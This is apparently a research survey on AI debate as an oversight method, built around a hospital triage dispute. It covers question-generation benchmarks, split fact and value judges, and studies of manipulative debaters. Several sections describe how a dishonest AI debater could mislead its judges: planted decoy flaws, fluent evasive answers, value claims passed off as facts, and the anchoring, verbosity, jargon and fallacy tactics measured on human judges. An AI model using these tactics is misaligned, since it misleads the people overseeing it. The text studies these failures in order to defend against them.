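Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested 11 models on 34 texts without showing them any examples. Average scores ranged from 41.8, for a small DeepSeek model, to 56.7, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

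Three models also labeled questions directly, without reference questions for comparison. Their agreement with human labels was close to chance, with a kappa of at most 0.1. In a debate about a new dispute, nobody will have prepared reference questions, so a model judge would have to recognize a good question without them.

### Writing questions and choosing among them

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which thirteen teams generated questions about the same 34 texts. Of the winner's 102 questions, 69 were judged useful (67.6%), compared with 54 (52.9%) for the better of two simple baseline systems. The winner's automatic score was only 50.0%, because many of its questions matched no reference question, but it rose after the organizers read those questions themselves. Automatic scoring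 can therefore undervalue questions that nobody thought of in advance, possibly including questions about a hidden value.

*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which has two steps. One model writes eight candidate questions, four with the text's argumentation schemes in the prompt and four without. A second model picks the best three. The winning entry used GPT-4o for both steps, but the team ran most of its experiments on smaller models. One of these experiments compared three ways of choosing from eight candidates.

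| Method of choosing | Useful questions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google | 59.3% |
| With perfect knowledge of the labels | 93.5% |

The candidates nearly always included enough useful questions, but the small model was only slightly better than chance at finding them. In a debate, it may be better to ask all eight questions than to choose among them. A fresh copy of Debater A could answer them outside the debate's word limit, and at 40 words per answer the judge would have only 320 words to read.

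The evidence that schemes help is mixed. In one comparison by Favero and colleagues, 57.7% of the chosen questions were useful without schemes, 56.5% with them, and 62.4% when the system pooled questions written both ways. But a similar pooled setup averaged only 57.2% over three runs on a larger set of texts. Three of the top four teams in the competition used schemes, while two other teams tried schemes but dropped them because the gain was too small. The organizers also report that schemes tended to make the questions more alike, in their overview in the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 12th Argument Mining Workshop* (2025).

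Schemes may still be worth including for a debate judge, regardless of their effect on the average score. For arguments from good consequences, Favero and colleagues used a template that includes the question of whether bad consequences outweigh the good ones. The Liverpool checklist doesn't include this question.

One team had two models debate whether a question was useful while a third picked the winner. This worked worse than asking a single model, partly because the debaters did not keep to their assigned positions.

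### Useful questions that miss the value premise

A question counts as useful if it challenges some argument in the text. "Did the trial include night shifts?" would qualify in the triage debate, but the answer wouldn't show how A weighs missed patients against false alarms. A system could score 100 without producing any questions about values. The labels record only usefulness, so they can't show how many of the 4,976 questions concern values.

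The *Moral Maze* texts offer weak evidence that values make it harder to ask valid critical questions. They had the largest share of invalid questions, about 26%, and the competing systems generally performed worst on them. However, they are also the most technical texts in the collection, so values may not be the reason.

In one real example, a speaker says that a form of capitalism "wasn't generating sufficient surpluses". The organizers list this question as useful: "How is 'sufficient surpluses' defined, and how would one measure it?" Like "safe enough", "sufficient" implies a standard that the speaker hasn't stated. That standard may be factual, such as the return that investors require, but a judge would have to ask to find out.

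That question would be a good start in the triage debate, but A could answer, "Safe enough means at most 300 false alarms per 10,000 patients." This answer still presents the limit as a fact, so the judge would then have to ask why the limit should be 300.

Another question on the same text also counts as useful, although it is only a request for evidence that the surpluses were insufficient. Models write many such questions. About half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, one of which was for asking what evidence the speaker gives for a claim. A judge who asks A for evidence that the tool is not safe enough treats that value judgment as something evidence could establish, and A can answer by citing the 900 false alarms. Similarly, a sample question on the website of HiTZ Center's *Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* is how Hillary Clinton's plan to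 "make the economy fairer" would benefit the working class, which leaves the meaning of "fairer" unexamined.

The benchmark's rules may even discourage the question a triage judge needs. Calvo Figueras and Agerri told the models not to introduce new concepts, for instance by suggesting possible answers, and not to ask for the speaker's opinion. An annotator could reasonably call "Is one missed patient worse than 30 false alarms?" invalid because it introduces a comparison A never made. The annotator could also reasonably reject "How many false alarms would you accept to prevent one missed patient?" because it asks for A's opinion.

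To use such a benchmark for debate, developers would need to change those rules. They could also test the relevant skill directly by removing a known value premise from each argument and counting how often one of a model's three questions asks for that premise.

### Supplying the missing premise

A model could also state the missing premise itself and ask the debater to accept or reject it. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) note that speakers leave premises out because they seem obvious or because the speakers would rather not have them examined. Their system turns a text into a diagram of its argument, and can also ask a language model to identify the unstated assumptions behind each inference.

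In an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, a teacher "will have to approve all students" because the college's board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The system adds the premise that the teacher is "obliged or compelled" to follow the board's priorities. "Compelled" supports a prediction about what the teacher will do, while "obliged" could mean that the teacher ought to do it. The added premise is as ambiguous as the original argument, so the judge still has to ask which meaning the speaker intends. Pirozelli and colleagues also warn that this step can produce trivial premises, which someone then has to filter out.

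Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, tested whether recovered premises complete an argument logically. They gave a language model a premise, a claim and the relation between them (support or contradiction), and asked it for the missing steps. Software then translated everything into logic and worked out the relation again. On 420 pairs, a third of them unrelated, accuracy was 42.6% with no added steps, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

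The model already had the correct relation when it wrote the steps, so the gain shows that it can connect a premise to a known conclusion. A debate judge needs to know whether people would dispute that connection.

One of their pairs contains the argument that landfills are bad for handling trash because they produce a lot of odor. When asked for a single step, the model wrote, "Odor is a negative environmental impact." That is a value premise, and it would help a judge see what the argument assumes. When asked for six steps, the model went through harmful gases, air pollution and human health before concluding, "Inadequate management makes landfills a bad solution."

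Feng and Hunter always discarded the sixth step because it often just repeated the claim. In this case, a debate tool that copied their procedure would delete the step that turns a list of harms into a verdict. Neither version includes a comparison between landfills and other ways of handling trash. The triage judge would face the same gap if a model recovered only "900 false alarms are too many", which leaves out how many would be acceptable to prevent one missed patient.

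### An "ought" in the wrong premise

When someone objects that a premise contains a hidden value, the judge must decide whether the objection is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of arguments about ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as its strength and correctness, and gave it an overall score.

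One of the arguments claims to derive an "ought" from an "is":

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because premise 1 only reports what someone believes. Another critique objects to premise 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. That critique received scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

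Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique a score of 0.9. It acknowledged that premise 1 describes a belief but still concluded that the premise contained a hidden value judgment. Cooper and colleagues call this one of the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and a fairly typical case of a model reaching a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models worked examples prevented some of these failures but not all.

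A debater could exploit the same mistake. Suppose A argues that the hospital's safety committee believes the tool ought to be rejected, and that the committee is always right about safety. A judge that looks for the word "ought" will challenge the first premise, which A can prove with meeting minutes. The value judgment is in the second premise, which contains no "ought" and sounds like a remark about the committee's track record.

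Cooper and colleagues compared models by checking whether each ranked pairs of critiques in the same order as the main expert. A wrong order added more to a model's error when the expert's two scores were further apart. GPT-5, from August 2025, had the lowest average error, 0.080, compared with 0.099 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.173 for random ranking. Two small models did no better than random. Letting models reason at length before answering made little difference.

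A second measure compared the ratings themselves. On 209 critiques that two experts both rated, the second expert's average error relative to the first was 0.139, and GPT-5's was 0.208. GPT-5, the best model, was approaching expert agreement but had not reached it. Most of these critiques may have nothing to do with hidden values, so the results reflect skill at judging philosophical objections in general.

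### Decoy weaknesses

A debater who expects a model to ask questions can distract it with claims that are easier to attack. Debater A might add that "the tool's developers have never run a hospital" or cite an outdated survey of staff. Questions about these claims are useful by the benchmark's definition, because the answers could undermine an argument in the text. A then loses nothing by conceding the point and looks candid, while nobody asks about the weight given to a missed patient.

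If one of eight candidate questions concerns that weight and the system picks three at random, it will pick that question 37.5% of the time. The winning system could lower that chance, because it instructed its selecting model to treat redundant candidates as important. That is sensible for an honest text, but if someone has planted a conspicuous flaw, several similar questions will be about that flaw and so appear important.

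The judge can remove most factual decoys by telling the questioner to assume the agreed measurements are true and to ask only what else the conclusion needs. The instruction has to be limited to measurements because A also presents "not safe enough" as a fact. A could still plant decoys about values, such as whether patients deserve to be treated by people. The judge can check for those by asking whether the verdict depends on the answer.

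### Fluent answers that avoid the question

The right question helps only if the judge notices when the debater doesn't answer it. If A is asked how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one missed patient, A might reply, "Sound clinical practice balances both kinds of error, and by that standard 900 false alarms are clearly excessive." The reply is on topic and sounds expert, but A hasn't said how many false alarms would be acceptable.

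No experiment in the benchmark tested answers like this, but one model judge's errors suggest that it might accept them. Calvo Figueras and Agerri examined the explanations of Prometheus 2, a small model built to evaluate other models' output. It often rated invalid or unhelpful questions as useful, and sometimes gave strained reasons for doing so. In one debate, Donald Trump said that the best person in his opponent's campaign was the mainstream media. A model asked how the mainstream media had influenced that "best person". Prometheus misread the remark in the same way and rated the question useful.

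A more reliable check is to test whether someone can use the answer. The judge could give A's reply and the trial's other figures to a model that hasn't seen the debate, and ask what A's verdict would be at 600 false alarms and at 800. If A had said that one missed patient is as bad as 20 false alarms, the model could work out that A would accept the tool at 600 and reject it at 800. It could only guess A's verdicts from the reply about sound clinical practice.

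A judge that accepts misreadings can also harm an honest debater. Suppose the questioner asks Debater B, "Why do you think false alarms are harmless?" B never said they were, but a judge that has accepted the question's assumption may mistake B's denial for evasion. The rules should let a debater reject such a question by quoting its own earlier words, and the judge should check the quotation before deciding whether B has failed to answer.

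## Separate judges for facts and for values

Good questions may get Debater A to admit that it counts one missed patient as equal to 20 false alarms. But the same judge must then decide whether that weighting is reasonable, and a judge who has deferred to A on pages of triage data may defer on this too. Split adjudication assigns factual subclaims to one judge and normative subclaims to another, then combines their findings.

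In the triage debate, the fact judge finds that the tool misses 20 fewer urgent patients than the nurses and raises 600 more false alarms. The value judge sets an exchange rate *r*, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed patient. The tool wins if *r* is above 30, and neither judge has to rule on the claim that it is "not safe enough".

The fact judge could be a model that reads every record of the trial. The value judge could be the hospital's board or a group of patients. They would have only one question to decide, and they have a better claim than a model to decide it.

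A value judge who knows that the tool needs a rate above 30 can decide the verdict by choosing the rate, so it would be better for the judge to set the rate before seeing the trial's totals. But a sensible rate depends on how a false alarm affects other patients. The value judge could write down several rates, such as 50 if a false alarm delays others by two minutes and 10 if it delays them by an hour. The fact judge would then find out how long the delay actually is.

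Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, observes that many proposals for handling values in research assume that values can be "packaged for transfer" from one group to another. The list of rates is such a package, and it is useful only if its author foresaw the facts that would matter. If the fact judge discovers something the list does not cover, such as staff ignoring the tool after many false alarms, the case has to go back to the value judge.

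The fact judge should report the estimated advantage of 20 patients and its 95% confidence interval, not just "no significant difference". If the tool and the nurses missed entirely different patients, the interval runs from about zero to 40 patients. This range matters because the tool would win at any rate above 15 if its advantage were 40 patients, but would not win at any rate if its advantage were zero.

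### The science court

*Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces a similar idea to 1967, when the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment". Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which combine unsettled science with moral or political choices. Governments usually asked a committee of scientists for advice, but the members often had fixed opinions and were accountable to no one. Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results.

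Journalists called this a science court. In 1976, a task force under President Ford, with Kantrowitz as chair, worked out a procedure:

1. Experts on each side list the factual claims that their case depends on.
2. The other side accepts or challenges each claim, and the accepted ones go on a list of agreed facts.
3. The experts argue about the challenged claims and cross-examine each other in public. The judges are scientists from neighboring fields, who understand the evidence but have no stake in the dispute.
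4. The judges publish a finding on each challenged claim or state that there is too little evidence for one.

In *Science Court Experiment*, Kantrowitz (1977) promised that the science court would not decide or recommend what the public should do. In *Can Government Deal with Science?*, Martin (1979) gives the example of the artificial sweetener saccharin. The court could decide whether saccharin causes cancer in people, and how often, but not whether the government should ban it. Martin's reason is that scientists' expertise should not give extra weight to their opinions on which risks are acceptable.

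### Why no science court ever sat

The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which factual questions matter is usually itself a value judgment. The triage trial supports this objection, because the nurses make fewer errors overall but the tool misses fewer urgent patients. Whoever chooses the question can therefore decide whether the nurses or the tool wins without saying anything false.

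Garfield (1989), in *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?*, cites the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who thought the separation might work for simple measurements. But people rarely fight over those, or can settle them without a court. Garfield also worried about the court's authority. If people took its findings as the last word, they might neglect the moral questions, and if they didn't, the court would be just another advisory panel. Split adjudication partly answers this worry, because its formula fixes how much each finding counts. For example, the value judge's rate determines how much weight the 600 extra false alarms get.

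Allan Mazur, a member of the task force who refereed the power-line experts' exchange, called the objection about separating facts from values a red herring. In *The Science Court*, Mazur (1993) reports on small trials at universities, including one on the "Star Wars" missile defense system and one on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal in New York State. Participants could discuss whether the chemicals had made neighbors ill without discussing what anyone owed them. Opponents also disagreed about fewer facts than they had expected. But these trials resembled college seminars, and Mazur had helped design the procedure, so they are weak evidence about AI debaters trained to win.

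The available data could never settle the few facts that remained in dispute. Mazur therefore concluded that the court didn't need judges and that a referee could help the two sides write separate lists of agreed and disputed facts. AI debate still needs someone to pick a winner, but in the triage debate, where both sides accept the trial's numbers, the fact judge would have little to decide.

About 250 people attended a meeting on the proposal in September 1976, and by January the leaders of 28 scientific organizations had endorsed a trial. But the project ended before anyone could test it fully, because Jimmy Carter became president and his administration had other priorities.

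The best opportunity to try a science court came in Minnesota in 1977, when Governor Rudy Perpich suggested one for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. A mediator negotiated with the utilities and the line's opponents, but they never agreed on a procedure, and the attempt had failed by the spring of 1978. Critics took this as proof that the idea would never work. According to Jurs, Kantrowitz answered in December 1978 that nobody had used the procedure in Minnesota, and that elsewhere even the threat of a science court had brought experts together to discuss routine breast X-rays for women under 50. Banks (1980) later concluded in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, based on the Minnesota case and earlier writing, that such a court could help with narrow regulatory questions while scientists were still arguing among themselves, but not after the public had joined the dispute.

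In Mazur's experience, the side losing the political fight always wanted a science court, and the winning side had to be pushed into it. The Minnesota protesters fit this pattern. Their December 1977 newsletter called for both a halt to construction and a science court, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*. If separate judges were optional in AI debate, a debater would probably ask for them whenever a single judge seemed to favor the opponent, so the developers should decide whether to use them before the debate begins.

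### Denver's police bullets

A dispute over Denver police bullets tested the separation of facts and values in practice. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how the police decided in 1974 to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they thought too weak to stop someone from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was said to flatten on impact and be less likely to pass through a person or ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries.

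Both sides brought in ballistics experts, and everyone argued for or against particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman thought this confused what a bullet should accomplish with what each bullet physically does. Policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while the ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

Hammond and Adelman first found out what mattered to the policymakers, which was stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. They then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these three dimensions, and combined weights and ratings with a formula:

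total score = (*w*₁ × *s*₁) + (*w*₂ × *s*₂) + (*w*₃ × *s*₃)

Each *w* is the weight of a dimension, and each *s* is a bullet's score on it, with higher scores for less injury and less danger. Hammond and Adelman gave the three dimensions equal weight. The bullet they recommended was better at stopping people than the old one, less likely to injure them seriously and less dangerous to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

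The new bullet was better than the old one on all three dimensions, so it won under any weights. The weights mattered only for choosing among the other candidates. The study therefore shows that separating the questions can reveal an option both sides prefer, but it is weaker evidence about cases where one side has to give something up, as in the triage debate, where neither the tool nor the nurses are better on both counts.

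Equal weights are also a value judgment, even if they look neutral. According to Dhami and Mumpower, the experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly confounded. If the two ratings measured much the same thing, giving each a third of the weight counted the same danger nearly twice.

A value judge may also find it hard to state a weight accurately. In 1955, Hammond reported on ten clinicians who judged the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. For each clinician, a statistical model used the judgments about 39 patients to estimate how much weight the clinician gave to each of four features of the test. It then predicted that clinician's judgments about the other 39, with a median correlation of 0.85 (1 would be perfect).

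Developers could infer the triage rate in the same way. They could show the value judge 40 pairs of imaginary triage methods, with different numbers of missed patients and false alarms, and ask which method in each pair is better. A debater would then have to influence a series of choices, which is harder than arguing for one number.

### Weights without ranges

A weight in the Denver formula means little until someone specifies the range of the scale. Suppose the value judge says that missed patients and false alarms "matter equally", so each gets a weight of one half. A common scoring method gives the best result on each measure 100 points and the worst 0. The table shows how the total scores change depending on which results are set at 0 and 100.

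| Results that set the ends of the scales | Tool | Nurses | False alarms equal to one missed patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool and the nurses only | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Also a method with 160 missed patients and 900 false alarms | 50 | 92 | 5 |
| Also a method with 40 missed patients and 2,100 false alarms | 83 | 50 | 90 |
| Every possible result, from 0 to 1,000 missed and 0 to 9,000 false alarms | 93 | 95 | 9 |

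In the first row, the best and worst results differ by 20 missed patients and by 600 false alarms, so equal weights mean that 20 missed patients are as bad as 600 false alarms. Adding a method that misses 160 patients widens the gap in missed patients to 120, so the same weights now mean that 120 missed patients are as bad as 600 false alarms.

Nobody would choose the added method in the second or third row, since the nurses beat one on both counts and the tool beats the other on false alarms while missing no more patients. But Debater A could propose the method in the second row "for completeness" and turn a tie into a clear win for the nurses, and Debater B could propose the one in the third row to make the tool win. The value judge can prevent this by giving a rate in actual patients and false alarms, such as "one missed patient is as bad as 40 false alarms", because adding options doesn't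 change what that rate means.

### When a panel contradicts its own members

Developers might use several judges to reduce individual errors. Suppose three judges agree that the tool raises 600 more false alarms. Each judge then estimates how many fewer urgent patients the tool will miss and chooses an exchange rate between missed urgent patients and false alarms.

| | Fewer missed patients | Exchange rate | Missed patients × rate | Verdict |
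|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | Adopt |
| Judge 2 | 25 | 20 | 500 | Reject |
| Judge 3 | 10 | 40 | 400 | Reject |
| Median of the panel | 20 | 40 | 800 | Adopt |

If the judges vote on the verdict, they reject the tool by two to one. But if the panel takes the median answer to each question and then applies the formula, the hospital adopts it. The hospital also adopts it if the judges vote yes or no on each premise, because two of the three think the tool will miss at least 20 fewer patients, and two think a missed patient is worse than 30 false alarms.

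Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed it in courts with several judges, where one majority can find that a contract existed and another that the defendant broke it, even though most judges would rule for the defendant. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid all such inconsistencies if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally and treats every proposition the same way.

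Split adjudication always decides premise by premise, so replacing one panel with two can reverse a verdict even if no judge changes their mind. Neither voting on premises nor voting on the verdict is always right. Voting on premises gives reasons that others can check, which is useful when the purpose is to expose a hidden value, while voting on the verdict avoids a result that most judges would reject. A dishonest debater who could choose the method after learning the judges' opinions would pick the one that favored its side.

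### Risk assessment and risk management

US regulators have long experience with a similar division. *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a National Research Council committee, distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a hazard causes, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. The committee wanted agencies to keep this distinction clear in their written work, but advised against moving assessment to a separate organization because assessors need to know what decision their work will inform.

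The committee also recognized that assessors must make many choices that evidence can't settle. For example, they must decide whether to count benign tumors in laboratory animals, and how to estimate the effect of a low dose on people from that of a high dose on rats. These choices can favor either caution or lower costs. The committee recommended written guidelines so that assessors would make them consistently across chemicals.

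A fact judge could use similar guidelines. The hospital might decide which chest pains count as urgent before anyone knows whether its definition helps the tool or the nurses.

In 1996, another National Research Council committee revised this approach in *Understanding Risk*. The committee argued that values matter from the beginning, when someone decides which harms to study and how to measure them, and that people affected by the final decision should take part at that stage. Analysts and the public would then alternate between gathering evidence and discussing it.

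The risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch gave an example of why the choice of measure matters. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in US coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Both statistics were correct. Someone concerned with the country's coal supply might prefer the per-ton figure, while a miner would probably prefer the per-miner figure.

Split adjudication can account for this by involving the value judge twice, first to say what the fact judge should count and later to set or confirm the exchange rate. This also answers part of Casper's objection, because the debaters no longer control which factual questions the fact judge considers.

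### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson would replace the fact judge with a market. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), he proposed that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that people bet on which policies would raise it. If the betting clearly indicated that a policy would raise welfare, the policy would become law.

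A hospital could define its measure as total harm, with one missed patient counting as *r* false alarms. In one market, people would bet on how much harm there would be next year if the hospital adopted the tool, and the organizers would cancel all bets if it didn't. In the other, they would bet on the harm if the hospital kept the nurses. If everyone expected the trial's results to continue, they would predict less harm with the tool if *r* were 50, and less with the nurses if *r* were 20.

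Betting penalizes false factual claims, because people who bet on them lose money. It doesn't correct a badly chosen *r*, and it gives debaters a strong reason to influence the definition of harm. The bets can also mislead about cause and effect. If people expected the hospital to adopt the tool only in a year when it had extra staff, they would predict less harm after adoption, although the extra staff would cause some of the reduction. Making a few of the decisions at random would help separate the tool's effect from that of the staff.

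AI developers could create a similar incentive without a market by asking the fact judge for forecasts and rewarding it for accuracy once the hospital has next year's results. They couldn't train a value judge this way, because no later measurement shows what *r* should have been.

### How a debater could exploit the split

The simplest trick is to send a value claim to the fact judge. If Debater A tags "the tool falls short of accepted practice" as fact, the fact judge may check what other hospitals do and uphold the claim, and the value judge never considers whether this hospital should follow them. The fact judge therefore needs to be able to return a claim. The science court's judges could report that there was too little evidence for a finding, but a triage judge needs two answers, "this needs more data" and "this needs a standard". If the judge could give only the first, A could present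 a disagreement about values as a gap in the research and ask the hospital to wait for another study.

A value judgment is harder to notice inside a calculation. Martin warned that mathematical models often assign numbers to quantities nobody has measured, and that each assignment implies a decision about how to act under uncertainty. Suppose the trial included no children, but a quarter of the hospital's urgent patients are children. A proposes assuming, "to be cautious", that the tool misses children at twice the rate it misses adults, while the nurses do equally well with both.

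The tool would then miss 50 of 1,000 urgent patients instead of 40, so its advantage over the nurses would fall from 20 patients to 10. It would beat them only at an exchange rate above 60. A value judge who had chosen 50 would have accepted the tool before A's assumption and would reject it afterward. Martin proposes identifying every such assumption and showing how it affects the answer. The fact judge should report the result with and without the assumption, and the value judge should decide how cautious to be.

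Debaters can also influence which dimensions the formula includes. A might ask for separate scores on false alarms, waiting times and staff workload, though all three could mostly reflect the same 600 extra alarms. If the nurses did better on these three, the tool did better on missed patients, and all four had equal weight, the nurses would get 75 points and the tool 25. With only false alarms and missed patients, they would tie at 50. Before accepting a new dimension, the value judge should ask whether the options would still differ on it if they produced the same number of false alarms. If not, the false-alarm score already covers it.

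The two judges may also understand the same word differently. The fact judge may take "missed" to mean that a patient was not marked urgent at the first assessment, while the value judge may imagine someone dying in the waiting room and set the rate at 50. Debater B gains from this confusion. Suppose staff would have noticed 15 of the 20 additional patients within minutes, before any harm was done. Only five cases would then match what the value judge had in mind, and 5 × 50 is 250, which is less than the 600 extra false alarms.

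Debater A can use "false alarm" in the same way if the value judge imagines alarms that each cause an hour's delay, while the fact judge counts alarms that a nurse dismissed in a minute. To prevent both tricks, the fact judge should send the value judge a definition and a few typical cases from the trial with each number. The value judge should set the rate for those cases and reject any description a debater substitutes for them.

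## How judges of AI debates respond to manipulative argument

Even when a decision is split between two judges, each judge still hears debaters who are arguing to win. Recent experiments on AI debate measured how far manipulative wording can move a judge and what happens when debaters are trained against a judge. Nearly all used questions with factual answers, so they are only indirect evidence about value premises presented as facts.

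### Detective debates

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University, 2026) tested manipulative arguments on human judges. It used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The judge had not read the story and saw only two openings, two arguments and two rebuttals.

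For each story, the researchers generated one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a manipulation:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one early point and measures everything else against it.
- Verbosity: the debater adds another reason, with more facts to support it.
- Jargon: the debater redescribes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Fallacies: the debater uses one of seven kinds of bad argument, such as begging the question, which means assuming the conclusion in a premise.

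This gave 68 debates. Each of the 369 people in the final sample judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by picking the side that accused the culprit.

| Debate | Judges | Share choosing side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side manipulative | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A manipulative | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B manipulative | 149 | 49.7% |

The average shift toward the manipulative side was 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), half the 17.2-point difference between the last two rows. Estimates for single manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because only 72 to 76 people saw each one.

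The first row complicates this result. If manipulation helped both sides equally, A's share should have been highest when A was manipulative, but it was highest in the plain debates. With only 72 judges, that could easily be chance. Still, the 8.6 points don't directly measure what a debater gains by replacing an honest speech with a manipulative one.

The evidence also differed slightly between versions. The verbose speeches included extra facts from the story, and a judge may reasonably give those facts weight. The opponent's speeches never changed, so the opponent could not respond to the manipulative wording, whereas a real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy.

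Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that had already worked on a model. Six language models judged each manipulative debate and its plain counterpart. A debate passed if at least one model moved toward the manipulative side and none moved away. Otherwise, the researchers generated a new version. First drafts would probably have moved people less, so the 8.6 points probably overstate the effect of a typical attempt. Training a debater also selects for arguments that win, so a trained debater's attempts would not be typical either.

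Another problem is that redrafting favors speeches that are more convincing for any reason, including better writing. The plain debates had to pass a quality check but did not have to move a model. To isolate the effect of the manipulation, the researchers would have to redraft plain speeches in the same way and keep the ones that moved a model.

### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any bias in the arguments. They reported bias in 55.2% of manipulative debates and 48.6% of plain ones. If half of all debates were manipulative, a report of bias would raise the probability that a debate was manipulative from 50% to only 53%. Just 30% of judges correctly named the manipulative side, and 11% named the type of manipulation.

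People who correctly identified the side that used the manipulation were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). Recognizing a manipulation may protect a judge, but people were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called the side they had rejected biased. People who said they were familiar with the manipulation in their debate were no better at identifying the side that used it.

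Overall accuracy was about 51% in both the plain and the manipulative debates. The manipulations supported the culprit's accuser as often as the other side, so their effects on accuracy canceled out and accuracy alone did not reveal the shift.

Of these manipulations, begging the question is the most like relabeling. Debater A would beg the question by saying, "The tool's unsafe number of false alarms shows that it is not safe enough." But the 76 people who judged fallacies saw several kinds, so there were too few people to estimate the effect of this one.

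Unlike the triage dispute, detective stories also contain clues that can correct a judge. In one story, a thief's high heels had marked the carpet. Among judges who explained their verdicts on that story, those who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, and the others 25%.

### Judges with prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied human judges who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. Over 448 debates, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and each group gained about seven points. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debates (71.1%) than after hearing the adviser (55.9%). The study also used claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

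In 140 adviser sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, with nobody to reply. The judge gave up the right answer about half the time. A judge in a debate can also hear only one side of a single point, for example if Debater B never challenges Debater A's use of "not safe enough".

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyzed 507 human decisions across five conditions. In the main condition, people chose between two claims about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate and chose again. About half started with a false general belief that made the false claim more plausible, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose substantially, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but two in five judges were still wrong after the debate, even though one side had defended the truth.

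Weaker model judges mostly did not improve. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models had probably already learned many of the facts, which left the stronger ones little room to improve.

Whether a judge checks objections may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on code and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, and in debates a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage,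 and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them.

A triage judge could make the same mistake by noting that A calls the claim a fact and B calls it a value, then moving on. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. If that holds for value premises, one well-aimed objection may help more than another full round of debate.

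### Panels of judges

The 2026 study of human decisions also tested whether several judges do better than one. The table shows the accuracy of human judges.

| How they decided | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
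| Discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the two voting methods produced statistically significant gains. The researchers calculated those results by grouping judgments that people had made separately, so nobody sat on a voting panel. Discussion after the debate added little or nothing.

Discussion sometimes made language models less accurate judges. The researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 opposing beliefs and put them on panels of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Without that requirement, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). Discussion helped panels of different models, raising the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those models also had different personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity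 helped. Adding judges without adding diversity did not help.

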